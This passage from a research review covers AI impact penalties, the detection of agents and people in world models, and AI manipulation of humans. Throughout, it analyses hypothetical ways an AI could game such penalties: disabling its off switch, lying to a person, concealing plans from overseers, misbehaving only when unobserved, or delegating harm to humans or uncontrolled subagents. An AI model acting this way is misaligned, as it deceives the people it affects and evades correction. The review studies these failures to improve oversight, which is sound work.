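The sum runs over all N states *x*, and R(s; x) scores how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. If that takes *n* steps, the score is γ to the power *n*, where γ is a discount rate like the one in the POWER formula. With γ at 1, the score is the chance of ever getting there. Because of the "max", only losses count, so the agent isn't penalized for making some states easier to reach.

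*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designer supply a set of extra reward functions alongside the real task. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

and the agent maximizes its task reward minus λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, nothing). The weight here is λ, and the division keeps the penalty on a sensible scale. The extra goals can be random. In Turner and colleagues' small test worlds, five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour, which they take as evidence that an action which spoils one goal tends to spoil many others.

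Turner and colleagues have this penalty count gains in ability as well as losses with an off switch in mind. An agent that expects someone to turn it off can do more if it disables the switch, so a penalty on losses alone would give it no reason to leave the switch working.

### Three baselines

The designer also has to choose the baseline. The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began. *Inaction throughout* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. *Inaction at each step*, also called the stepwise baseline, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

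Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines in gridworlds. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent has an unrelated errand. Under the starting-state baseline, an agent with either relative reachability or the attainable-utility measure took the sushi off the belt, because once the person eats it, every state with sushi in it becomes unreachable. An agent with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone. Both inaction baselines solved the problem, because the person also eats the sushi in the world used for comparison.

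Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted caused a different problem. In another test, the agent got a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. It collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase had broken in the comparison world. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. The stepwise baseline prevents it because each new comparison starts from the current state, in which the vase has already been rescued.

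The stepwise baseline needs an addition to catch delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the conveyor belt does no damage at that moment, and when the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The fix is to compare two forecasts, one in which the agent takes the action and then stays idle, and one in which it stays idle from the start.

Turner and colleagues say the stepwise baseline is meant to allow for the responses of "other agents implicitly present in the environment", such as humans. Their tests barely examine those responses. In one, a human paces back and forth. Bumping into him removes him from the grid and takes two points off a score hidden from the agent, the same deduction as for wedging a crate in a corner. No one in either set of experiments can be persuaded of anything, so the tests couldn't have detected an agent that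 achieves its goals by persuading people. They are good evidence about whether an agent will knock people over or take their food.

### Who pays for the broken vase?

Before working on attainable utility, Turner considered what happens when people do react. In his example, an AI pushes a vase to the left, and a person then decides to break it. The person could break it only because the AI had moved it.

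If the AI is penalized when a person breaks a vase, it gains from stopping the person. It could guard the vase, lock the person out or keep everyone still. Turner calls this behavior *clinginess* and traces it partly to models in which people are only objects. In such a model, a person who may break a vase is a hazard like a loose shelf, and the AI has the same reason to restrain the person as to secure the shelf.

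If the AI is not penalized for what people do, it gains from getting them to do the damage, which is called *scapegoating*. For instance, it could threaten the person into breaking the vase and avoid the penalty. The table shows how the choice of baseline determines whether the AI has this incentive.

| Baseline | Charge if the AI moves the vase and the person breaks it | Charge if the person breaks a vase the AI never touched | How the AI could pay less |
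|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Moving and breaking | Breaking | Stop anyone from breaking any vase |
| Inaction throughout | Moving and breaking | None | Move the vase, then stop the person |
| Inaction at each step, immediate effects only | Moving | None | Leave the breaking to the person |
| Inaction at each step, with forecasts | Moving and breaking, both charged when the AI moves the vase | None | Make sure beforehand that the person won't break it |

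Turner tried to fix the comparison with a world where the AI never acts by having the person in that world behave as if the AI had acted. This allows for people changing their minds in response to the AI, but it fails for the vase. The person in the comparison world tries to break a vase that is still out of reach, so the vase survives there and the AI is penalized anyway.

Turner's final scheme works step by step and penalizes the AI only for the effects of its own actions, not for those of the person's choices. It assumes that the AI can predict everything perfectly and has already been told which parts of the world are people, which is a research problem in itself. Even under both assumptions, the AI can avoid the penalty by corrupting the person. Turner concluded that designers must choose between penalizing the AI for everything, which encourages it to take away people's freedom to act,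 and excusing it for what people do, which is safe only if nobody can corrupt those people. He thought that distinguishing a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for their own reasons probably requires a value judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Krakovna agreed that the stepwise scheme leaves an AI with a reason to influence people, because it can act through them without penalty. She was less sure that an AI penalized for human reactions would restrain people. Restraining them is a large effect too, so the AI might do better to avoid influencing them unduly in the first place. This seems right for drastic restraint, but locking a door is a small change by most measures and can keep a person away from a vase all day.

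### Causation doesn't supply a cut-off

One might hope to settle who pays by asking what caused what. Turner's forest-fire series shows why this doesn't work. He imagines five ways of being behind a small fire in California:

1. lighting it openly;
2. deliberately persuading someone to light it;
3. inciting someone without meaning to, though perhaps predictably;
4. starting a fairly complicated chain of events that convinces someone to light it;
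5. setting off a butterfly effect that ends in a fire.

In each case there is a fire if he acts and no fire if he doesn't, so a test based on that difference treats all five the same. Most people would hold him responsible in the first two cases and excuse him in the last, but Turner suspects this is because people can't foresee the later results of their actions. An agent with complete knowledge would have chosen the fire in every case.

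It is therefore natural to penalize only effects that the AI can predict. Naiff and Goel (2023) argue for this limit in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field. Lifting a finger might change the weather, or delay a conception by seconds and so alter who is born, and no useful penalty could count such effects. But Krakovna has pointed out that if unpredictable effects aren't penalized, an AI gains by causing harm through long causal chains that the penalty's forecasts don't cover. She could see no easier remedy than limiting how well the AI can model the consequences of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

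Foreseeability wouldn't distinguish influence on people from influence on things, because a skilled persuader can predict a listener better than a gardener can predict a bonfire. The series also doesn't account for whether the persuader told the truth.

### Does it help to measure the AI's own abilities?

Turner came to think the problem was asking which effects belong to the AI. Attainable utility preservation avoids that question by measuring how an action changes the AI's own ability to achieve various goals. He argued that this avoids both sides of the dilemma. The AI has no reason to shift blame, because the penalty doesn't assign any. It also has little reason to restrain people, because doing nothing never incurs a penalty, the baseline is updated as events happen, and no later action can cancel a penalty the AI has already incurred.

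Turner's off-switch example shows how the penalty works when a person is involved. An AI has three extra goals, each worth 1 if the AI stays on and 0 if it doesn't, and it expects with 95% probability that a human will switch it off. Disabling the switch would raise its expected score on every goal by 0.95, so the average change is also 0.95. Dividing this by the impact of a small reference action, here 0.5, gives a penalty of 1.9. The AI doesn't disable the switch, because its task can never be worth more than 1.

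That is a good result, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the human. If a timer were 95% likely to cut the power, disabling it would also incur a penalty of 1.9. The AI defers to the person only as much as it would to anything else that was equally likely to cut the power.

The same holds for gaining influence. In the three-outcome example from the discussion of POWER, making the half-compliant person fully compliant raised the AI's POWER by 1/8, and so did repairing the faulty machine. The attainable-utility penalty is therefore 1/8 for either action. It is also 1/8 for persuading the person to ignore the AI's requests altogether, because the penalty counts decreases as well as increases.

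Relative reachability does worse here because it counts only losses. With the half-compliant person, the AI can reach any chosen outcome with probability 2/3. If she stops listening, that probability falls to 1/3, and the measure penalizes the AI for a loss of 1/3 on each outcome. If she becomes completely obedient, it rises to 1, and the AI receives no penalty. This penalty would give an AI a reason to keep people from becoming more independent of it, but no reason to avoid making them more obedient.

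Turner's claim about scapegoating also seems too strong. Naiff and Goel review an argument that an AI can get around a penalty that limits its own abilities by building a second agent that it doesn't control. The penalty applies to what the first AI can do, so the second agent's abilities don't count. Naiff and Goel add that the AI could get the same benefit by persuading a human to act for it. A person who waits for the AI's orders adds to its abilities and so increases the penalty, but a person who pursues its plan on their own initiative may add nothing, even if they do more damage.

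The other objection is that the penalty can give an AI a reason to keep people from reacting to its plans. Because the penalty includes forecasts, the AI is penalized for the reactions it expects before they happen. Defenders of the stepwise baseline see this as an advantage, since a considerate person also prefers plans that won't cause an uproar. Once the AI has acted, the reactions are part of the next baseline, so stopping them would be penalized as a new impact. But before it acts, the AI can lower its forecast by hiding the plan or arranging things so that nobody can respond. Turner listed "clinginess and concealment" among the tricks that might defeat his penalty. He also observed that if people switch off an AI when they catch it misbehaving, it will misbehave in small ways only when it is practically sure they won't find out.

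He proposes a further penalty of 1.01, more than the AI can gain from any task, for every action that doesn't advance the AI's main goal more than doing nothing would. This would stop an AI from locking someone's door merely to reduce a forecast. It wouldn't stop the choir's agent from telling Ana that the heating will be off, because the lie advances the agent's main goal, the concert.

### Can an impact measure be neutral about values?

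Much of the appeal of impact penalties was that they might work without any account of what people care about. Turner presented attainable utility preservation as neutral in this sense. Krakovna came to disagree, saying in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both neutral about values and useful. She credited this point to the AI researcher Rohin Shah.

One of her examples, which she attributes to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, is a robot that takes a short cut and knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but if it was special, the robot has destroyed something. Telling the two cases apart requires information about what people want. Naiff and Goel give a larger example, also from Armstrong, in which an AI's actions might shift the Earth's balance slightly and, over a billion years, move the planets a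 long way. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison.

Krakovna had a similar worry about attainable utility with random goals, because most such goals would depend on things people don't care about, like the positions of air molecules. Turner replied that his penalty is defined in terms of what the AI observes and does, so nobody has to specify which features of the world matter. If so, Ana's choices affect the penalty only through what the AI can go on to observe.

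Designers can give up neutrality without teaching an AI all of human values. Krakovna suggested that a penalty containing some information about preferences could still be useful, because a separate low-impact term would be easier for people to inspect. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree more about what is impactful than about what is good. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people disagree about impact, a cautious designer could count an act as impactful if anyone thinks it is.

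This is less helpful for ordinary influence. Almost everyone would agree that persuading Ana to give up her booking has some impact on her, whether the reasons given are true or false. The two cases differ in whether the influence was acceptable, and judging that requires a view about values.

### The six routes under a penalty

The table shows what the choir's agent would be penalized for on each route, other than the choir having a venue at all. It assumes that Ana decides one step after the agent acts.

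| Route | Inaction throughout | Inaction at each step, immediate effects only |
|---|---|---|
| A. Rent another hall | Other hall taken | Other hall taken |
| B. Alter the database | Record changed, Ana's booking lost | Record changed, Ana's booking lost |
| C. True reasons | Ana's booking given up | The message |
| D. False heating story | Ana's booking given up | The message |
| E. £200 | Ana's booking given up, money spent | The offer |
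| F. Reserve the parking | Ana's booking given up, parking taken | Parking taken |

With forecasts, the stepwise penalties return to those in the middle column. Without them, every route that depends on Ana's decision is penalized less than the agent's effect on her would suggest. This is a mild form of scapegoating, because the agent gets the town hall and the loss of the booking is attributed to Ana. True reasons and the false heating story carry the same penalty in both columns.

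A more detailed model might penalize the lie and the honest message differently, but it wouldn't always penalize the lie more. Suppose the state includes what Ana believes about the heating. The agent can undo a false belief later by telling her the truth, but it can't easily make her forget good reasons. Relative reachability, which penalizes irreversible change, would then penalize the honest message more. If the state also includes her memory of being lied to, the lie becomes irreversible too, and so does every other conversation anyone has with her.

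Attainable utility preservation gives an equally odd result. If Ana discovers the lie, she will be less willing to help the choir again, and the agent is penalized for the lost ability. The agent is also penalized for the ability it gains if honest reasons make her trust it more. The message with the smallest penalty leaves her trust unchanged, and a lie she never discovers would do that.

The stepwise baseline also discourages the agent from fixing problems. Krakovna gave up on this baseline because of a case in which a robot opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the open door and any wind or burglars that come in, so closing the door counts as a new impact. Similarly, once Ana believes the heating will be off, her false belief is part of the baseline, and the agent would incur a penalty for correcting it.

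Krakovna now prefers to compare the agent's effects with something closer to inaction throughout. This would reward closing the door, as well as telling Ana the truth and giving her back the hall. But it gives the agent the same reason to reverse an honest swap that Ana is happy with, since in the comparison world she never made one. Krakovna's answer to bad offsetting is to write a better task reward, for example by rewarding the agent for having a hall on the day rather than for booking one. That keeps the choir in the hall, but it doesn't specify which of its effects on Ana the agent should undo.

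People's unpredictability adds a difficulty that Krakovna had not solved. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and eat the sushi. The agent should be penalized for removing the sushi if nobody was coming, and should leave it alone if someone was. Averaging over the two possibilities gets neither case right, so the penalty should compare the outcome with one particular course of events. A simulation can find that course by replaying the same random numbers, but nobody can replay Ana's week to see whether she would have moved the chess club anyway.

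### Penalties for language-model agents

Most of this work used tiny worlds whose states could be listed in a table, and researchers have only recently tried similar penalties on agents built from language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the research from relative reachability to these agents, but finds that work on them has mostly studied harmful side effects during evaluation. Some safeguards also block actions that are hard to reverse. Such a rule can protect a database, but it can't distinguish an honest email from a dishonest one, because both are equally hard to reverse once sent.

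*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the closest descendant of attainable utility preservation. The method still compares each action the main AI is considering with a cautious baseline action, but it uses scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models, instead of measuring what the AI could achieve. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for the baseline. The penalty's weight automatically rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below a target the designer picks.

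They tested this on text adventure games full of moral choices, with five overseers that separately judged harm, dishonesty, unfairness, broken trust, and respect for other people's autonomy and consent. With a target of 10%, the rate of ethical violations in one game fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average score dropped from 54 to 49. In another game, the rate fell from 30% to 8.2%, but the score dropped from 435 to about 332.

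This method treats people very differently than the earlier penalties do. People in these games matter because a judge has instructions to consider consent and honesty, so giving someone true reasons would probably score quite differently from telling them a false story about the heating. Those instructions contain the values that Turner hoped to do without. The method therefore supports Krakovna's view, though the games show only that such judges can recognize bad treatment of fictional characters in a few lines of text. The evidence is also limited because a language model decided which actions counted as violations.

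The penalty still adds up differences in either direction, so the AI is also penalized for respecting someone's consent more than the baseline does. The result still depends on the baseline, too. The games had no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations as the baseline. The guarantee covers a long-run average, so a 5% target would allow the choir's agent to mistreat one person in twenty. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

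In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents asked one another for favours, some of which were traps that would harm an absent team. Ana is in a similar position when the choir asks its agent to edit the database. A penalty on harmful favours cut the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the added safety came from agents helping less. The success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

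The researchers also tried an automatic check that told agents about errors their earlier changes had caused for others. The results suggest that agents given this feedback can find safer ways to keep granting favours. Such a check needs a visible error to report, such as broken code. If Ana believes the story about the heating, she won't report a problem, so the check would have no error to detect.

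## Can a formal model find which parts of the world are people?

Turner's scheme for excusing an AI from the effects of other people's choices assumed that somebody had told the AI which parts of the world were people. Any rule that treats Ana differently from the parking spaces needs the same information. Designers often supply it by labelling variables by hand, which works only when the world is small enough to label. Some researchers have instead looked for definitions that would let a computer find the relevant parts by itself. They define an *agent*, which is roughly a system that acts in pursuit of a goal and need not be a person.

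### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit fits this definition, because it would charge something else if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not fit, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

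Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and goes left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. An ordinary causal graph has one variable for the mouse's choice, one for its position and one for whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a second variable for each, called a *mechanism*, that describes how it works. The three mechanisms are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the cheese's usual place.

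The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed and checks whether the mouse's rule changes. Each change lasts for many rounds so that the mouse can learn about it. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse learns to go left, and the graph gets an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's. If the ice now makes the mouse slip more often than not, the mouse also reverses its choice, which adds an arrow from the ice's mechanism. These arrows run from the consequences of a choice back to the rule for making it.

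Further checks separate what the mouse wants from what only helps it get what it wants. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. The mouse's response to the cheese doesn't depend on anything further down the chain, and stops only if the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. An arrow that behaves like this marks the cheese as a goal and the choice as a decision.

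The result is a causal influence diagram in which the label "decision" comes from experiments rather than from the modeller. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right diagram under five assumptions. These include that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can change every mechanism, so the procedure would be hard to run on a real town.

### A thermostat and a caretaker

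Suppose the town hall has a heating unit with two settings, 1 for warm air and 0 for cool air. In some weeks a thermostat controls the switch, and in others the caretaker does. Both set it to 1 when the hall is below 19°C and to 0 when it is above, so someone who saw only the switch couldn't tell which of them was controlling it.

The test needs three variables: the controller's setting, the hall's temperature and the comfort of the people in it. Their mechanisms are, respectively, the controller's rule, how the setting changes the temperature, and the temperature people like.

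| Change, lasting several weeks | Thermostat | Caretaker |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer swaps the ducts, so that 1 cools and 0 warms | Still chooses 1 when the hall is cold, and makes it colder | Learns to choose 0 when the hall is cold |
| The engineer swaps the ducts, but nobody uses the hall | Same as above | Has no reason to change his rule |
| A dance class that likes 15°C takes over the hall | Still aims for 19°C | Aims for 15°C |
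| The dance class arrives, but the switch has stopped working | Same as above | Has no reason to change his rule |

The swapped ducts change the caretaker's rule only when somebody is there to feel the cold, so temperature matters to him as a means. The dance class changes his rule as long as the switch works, so comfort is his goal and the setting is his decision. Nothing changes the thermostat's rule, so the graph contains no agent in the weeks when it controls the heating. The tester could also save time by telling the caretaker about the ducts. Kenton and colleagues think people pass this test reliably, partly because they are so easy to inform.

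The thermostat can pass too if the experiment starts early enough. Designers who knew that the unit would work backwards would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. They apply the same reasoning to a policy that an AI system has learned by trial and error. Once training ends, the policy doesn't respond to changes, though retraining would produce a different one. They add that someone looking for goal-directed behaviour will often want to include the creation process, since simple agents get much of their direction from it.

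Whether the designer counts as part of the thermostat depends on what the tester allows to happen between the change and the measurement. A tester who swaps the ducts and checks a week later finds no agent, but one who waits for the factory to send a new model finds an agent made of a thermostat and several engineers. If the caretaker notices the cold and rewires the thermostat, the two adapt together. People do the adapting in these last two cases, but the test attributes it to the whole system.

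Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a decision problem it is solving. This test ignores how the machine was created, so applying it to a thermostat doesn't involve the thermostat's engineers, but it requires access to the internal states.

### Agents as systems that a goal predicts

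An observer can rarely rewire the world to see who reacts. The method that Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose needs only a record of what went into a system and what came out. It compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn". An *agent* has a goal and usually picks one of the best actions for reaching it. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, shared among all the rules or goals under consideration. Bayes' rule then gives

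P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The researchers tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle could respond only to the square in front of it and its own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. Under the agent explanation, its goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times more probable under the agent explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was favoured by a factor of more than 200 million. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent. One that changed goals halfway looked more like a device until the researchers allowed agents to switch goals, which any method for finding people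 would surely need to do.

The thermostat is a borderline case. Orseau and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, point out that "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions of it. In an ordinary week the caretaker is also borderline, because he works the switch in exactly the same way. The method could tell them apart only if the record included something like the swapped ducts, after which no simple fixed rule would fit the caretaker's behavior.

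Kenton and colleagues criticize the method for considering only what a system actually does, since the rock in the pipe could then pass as an agent by accident. The two approaches also classify some AI systems differently. The Go program AlphaGo contained a network that chose good moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for explaining this network in terms of goals, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its internal weights. But the network no longer changes after training, so under Kenton and colleagues' definition it generally wouldn't be an agent unless one included its training.

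A later measure, proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024), gives a degree instead of a yes or no. It measures how well one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal with some level of skill, which need not be perfect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) replies that no such measure is objective. For example, it may be unclear whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. The paper also considers a maze with two mice. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects from the first, and the calculation becomes unmanageable as the number of possible decisions rises. The choir's agent and Ana are in the same position whenever they negotiate.

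Experiments, where they are possible, can answer part of the question about the cheese. The empty hall showed that the caretaker wanted users to be comfortable and didn't want warmth for its own sake. But he may want them to be comfortable only to keep his job, and checking that would take another experiment.

### Boundaries and Markov blankets

The other approach looks for an edge between a system and its surroundings. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside, and the reverse also holds:

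P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

Ana's Markov blanket might consist roughly of her skin, senses and muscles. If you knew everything about those, also knowing the weather outside would not help you infer her thoughts.

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, uses this idea to define a living system. He divides the world into the system's interior, or *viscera*, an *active boundary* through which it acts, a *passive boundary* through which it perceives, and the environment. Real boundaries leak, so he measures the leakage in each direction. *Infiltration* is the information the environment contains about the system's next interior state and actions, beyond what the system's present interior, actions and perceptions already provide. *Exfiltration* is the corresponding leak outwards. To count as living, the system must also make decisions that keep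 this arrangement going.

Critch hopes AI systems could respect such boundaries without knowing each person's preferences. He also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. If two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA, Alex crosses Bailey's boundary. But Alex doesn't violate it as long as Bailey's own decision process is still working and opens the boundary.

This seems to describe honest dealing well, but infiltration doesn't identify dishonest dealing. The false story about the heating reaches Ana through her eyes or ears, just as the true reasons do. Both pass through the passive boundary, so neither counts as a leak. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who liked the proposal very much, also doubted that boundaries divide neatly into active and passive parts. In a handshake, for instance, both people control the position of Ana's hand.

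Demski (2023) presents a more basic objection in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, crediting it to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose the model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment. A blanket is then a fixed set of these variables, which can surround a chair or a person walking a fixed route. But if Ana turns left or right depending on what somebody tells her, no fixed set of regions always contains all of her and nothing else. The modeller could use a variable for "Ana, wherever she is", but defining it would require already knowing which parts of the world are Ana, so the blanket would no longer be needed to find her.

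The researcher John Wentworth answered that a blanket can consist of any quantities that make the two sides independent. The temperature of Ana's skin is a valid quantity even though her skin moves. Demski accepted this and withdrew the claim that blankets can't work. He still saw a difficulty, because quantities defined so freely may have no clear place in a causal graph, and Critch needs causes to tell perception from action. Wentworth conceded that the simplest version of the idea doesn't specify where the agent is.

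Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, offer a practical solution to the problem of movement. Their algorithm labels each piece of a system as object, boundary or environment, lets the labels change over time, and selects the labelling that gives the simplest account of the whole. They tested it on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. An older method with fixed blankets always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often picked out whichever balls were moving, even as the motion passed from one side to the other. It also followed a flame along a fuse, although the flame is made of different matter at every moment.

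That handles movement fairly well, at least in small simulations, but the algorithm finds objects of every kind. A flame has a boundary just as Ana does. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock has one too.

Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, searched for agents directly in unlabeled simulated data. His program tended to merge agents into one when they interacted or shared resources. It also treated separate solar panels as a single agent because they all responded to the sun the same way. It might merge Ana and the choir's agent as soon as they began exchanging messages. Zarncke adds that the method needs data from inside an agent, which nobody can collect from a human in enough detail.

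### Who chooses the variables?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the model includes. If the heating test had left out comfort, it would have identified temperature as the caretaker's goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the point to four conditions that a standard account sets for agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to what happens. They argue that each depends on a choice by the observer. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could be said to have that as its goal, and a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well fits any behaviour.

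Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. Some choices of variables can still be better than others, since a model that left out the caretaker's ability to learn would make bad predictions about the swapped ducts. Abel and colleagues mention predictive usefulness as one possible way to choose.

Accurate prediction may not be enough for a safety rule, though. A model that represents Ana only as transition probabilities may predict very well, but it has no variable for her decision, so no algorithm could find her in it.

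### Five hard cases

The table shows how each approach would probably classify some harder cases.

| Case | Adapts when consequences change? | Does a goal predict it better than a rule? | Has a boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who gives the hall to whoever the database lists | Not while she sticks to the rule | No | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Usually | Yes, in a loose sense |
| Trading program with fixed weights | Only through retraining | Probably | Depends on where the modeller draws it |
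| Language-model agent | Probably, if somebody tells it | Usually | Hard to locate, since it may run on many computers |
| Sleeping person | Not until she wakes | No | Yes |

The clerk is a person, and she would drop her rule if she learned that following it would start a fire. On an ordinary day, though, she looks like a device. Kenton and colleagues say that humans can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others. The agent can use the clerk by altering the database because she does her job predictably. A safety rule that protected people only while they were adapting would therefore fail to protect her while the agent was using her.

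The sleeper passes the adaptation test if the tester waits until morning, but the same allowance made the thermostat and its factory count as an agent. A time limit would not separate people from machines, because a trading program that retrains every night adapts sooner than a patient who spends a month in a coma.

A company passes easily, and the example that introduced the definition was a firm setting its prices. Language models seem to pass too. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a model trained only to imitate text isn't goal-directed, but developers typically make it goal-directed through instruction training and human feedback. Even if such an agent's weights are frozen, it can behave differently after receiving a message that a button now does something else.

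AI assistants pose a further difficulty because Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns all of a human's and a robot's decisions to one agent when the two share exactly the same goal. The researchers regard this as an error and hope to correct it. Until they do, the better an assistant serves Ana, the harder it will be to distinguish the two using the algorithm.

### Agency is not personhood

One response is to make the definition stricter. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a goal assigned by a designer doesn't count, because an organism's goals come from keeping itself alive. Agency also requires the organism to adjust how it interacts with the world in light of what hasn't happened yet. This definition would exclude the thermostat and perhaps the trading program, but a fox behind the hall would presumably qualify along with Ana.

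Other definitions are much easier to meet. *From Prediction to Self* (2026), a study of very small neural networks, says that a system has agency over something it observes if its actions measurably affect that thing. A system passes the test if knowing its own action helps it predict what it will observe next, and if its predictions get worse when the experimenter hides that action. A thermostat with a small program for predicting the hall's temperature could probably pass.

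Neither change helps much, because both definitions are about how a system works. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society assigns, not a property to discover in the thing itself. A society can give a ship obligations, for instance so that somebody can hold it responsible for damage, or give others obligations to a river. On this view, no experiment on the caretaker could show that he is a person. Someone who thinks personhood depends on consciousness would reject this account, but none of the tests detects consciousness either.

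Designers could have the agent treat anything that answers a message as a person, instead of trying to detect people. The agent would then sometimes be polite to a booking program, which does little harm. The rule would do more harm if it also gave a hostile program a right to refuse. Proposals to measure human power require the same choice, since someone has to decide who counts as human before calculating anything. The rule also wouldn't protect people who never send messages, such as the members of Ana's chess club.

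### A person is also a physical thing

Even a perfect list of people would not let us sort an agent's actions into those that affect people and those that affect things. Suppose somebody puts a sedative in Ana's tea and she agrees to everything in the next email. The drug acts on her body by ordinary chemistry, and it also changes her choice. In a graph like those Kenton and colleagues use, the drug changes her rule for choosing but not the consequences of each choice.

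In Critch's terms, the drug looks like infiltration, since it affects Ana's interior without passing through her senses. But a modeller who counts the lining of her gut as part of the passive boundary would classify the drug's entry as a kind of perception. It is more useful here to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. A sedative crosses a patient's boundary without violating it if she agrees to take it before an operation, but Ana hasn't agreed to the drug.

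Less drastic cases are harder. If the choir's agent can control the hall's heating, it could make its story to Ana true by turning off the boiler. The room would cool, the chess players would get cold, and Ana would decide to move the club. This action influences both a thing and a person, and finding Ana in the graph doesn't change that.

Kenton and colleagues' test can still show whether the effect on Ana explains the agent's action, which is a narrower question. If the agent would have left the heating on had Ana not minded the cold, it turned the heating off to influence her. If it would have turned it off anyway, perhaps to save money, her departure was a side effect. The test also distinguishes an agent that reserves the parking to push Ana out from one that reserves it for the singers' cars, which Dahl's measure couldn't do.

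They apply this test to a system that recommends content. Earlier researchers had proposed training such a system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if that model is built from past users' clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to content also changes the predicted clicks, and therefore the system's policy. By this test, the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its designers meant to remove the incentive.

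## When does influence on a person count as manipulation?

An AI that talks to people will change what some of them think, so a definition of manipulation that covered all influence would cover every chatbot. Some researchers come close to this by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) objects that this would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises for students. The program is meant to change what students believe about maths, and they may have asked it to. A workable definition has to distinguish manipulation from other influence, and researchers disagree about which criteria to use.

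### Four criteria

Carroll and colleagues find four features in earlier definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these into their own definition because including any of them causes some problems.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour earns it more reward in training. A recommender system, which chooses posts or videos for a user, often earns reward for clicks. This gives it an incentive to make its users more predictable, since predictable people are easier to get clicks from. An untrained neural network with random settings has no such incentive, but by an extraordinary fluke it could still produce a very manipulative message, so incentives aren't strictly necessary for manipulation. They aren't sufficient either, because a system may never learn to act on them.

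*Intent* separates systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that do so by accident. A system has intent if an observer can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. A recommender that draws users into long video series, and finds a new way to do so when the old one stops working, would probably qualify, but one that shows such a series once while trying random choices in training would not. There is no agreed way to measure intent. One proposal is to check whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and gained from it, but researchers can rarely tell what a language model foresees.

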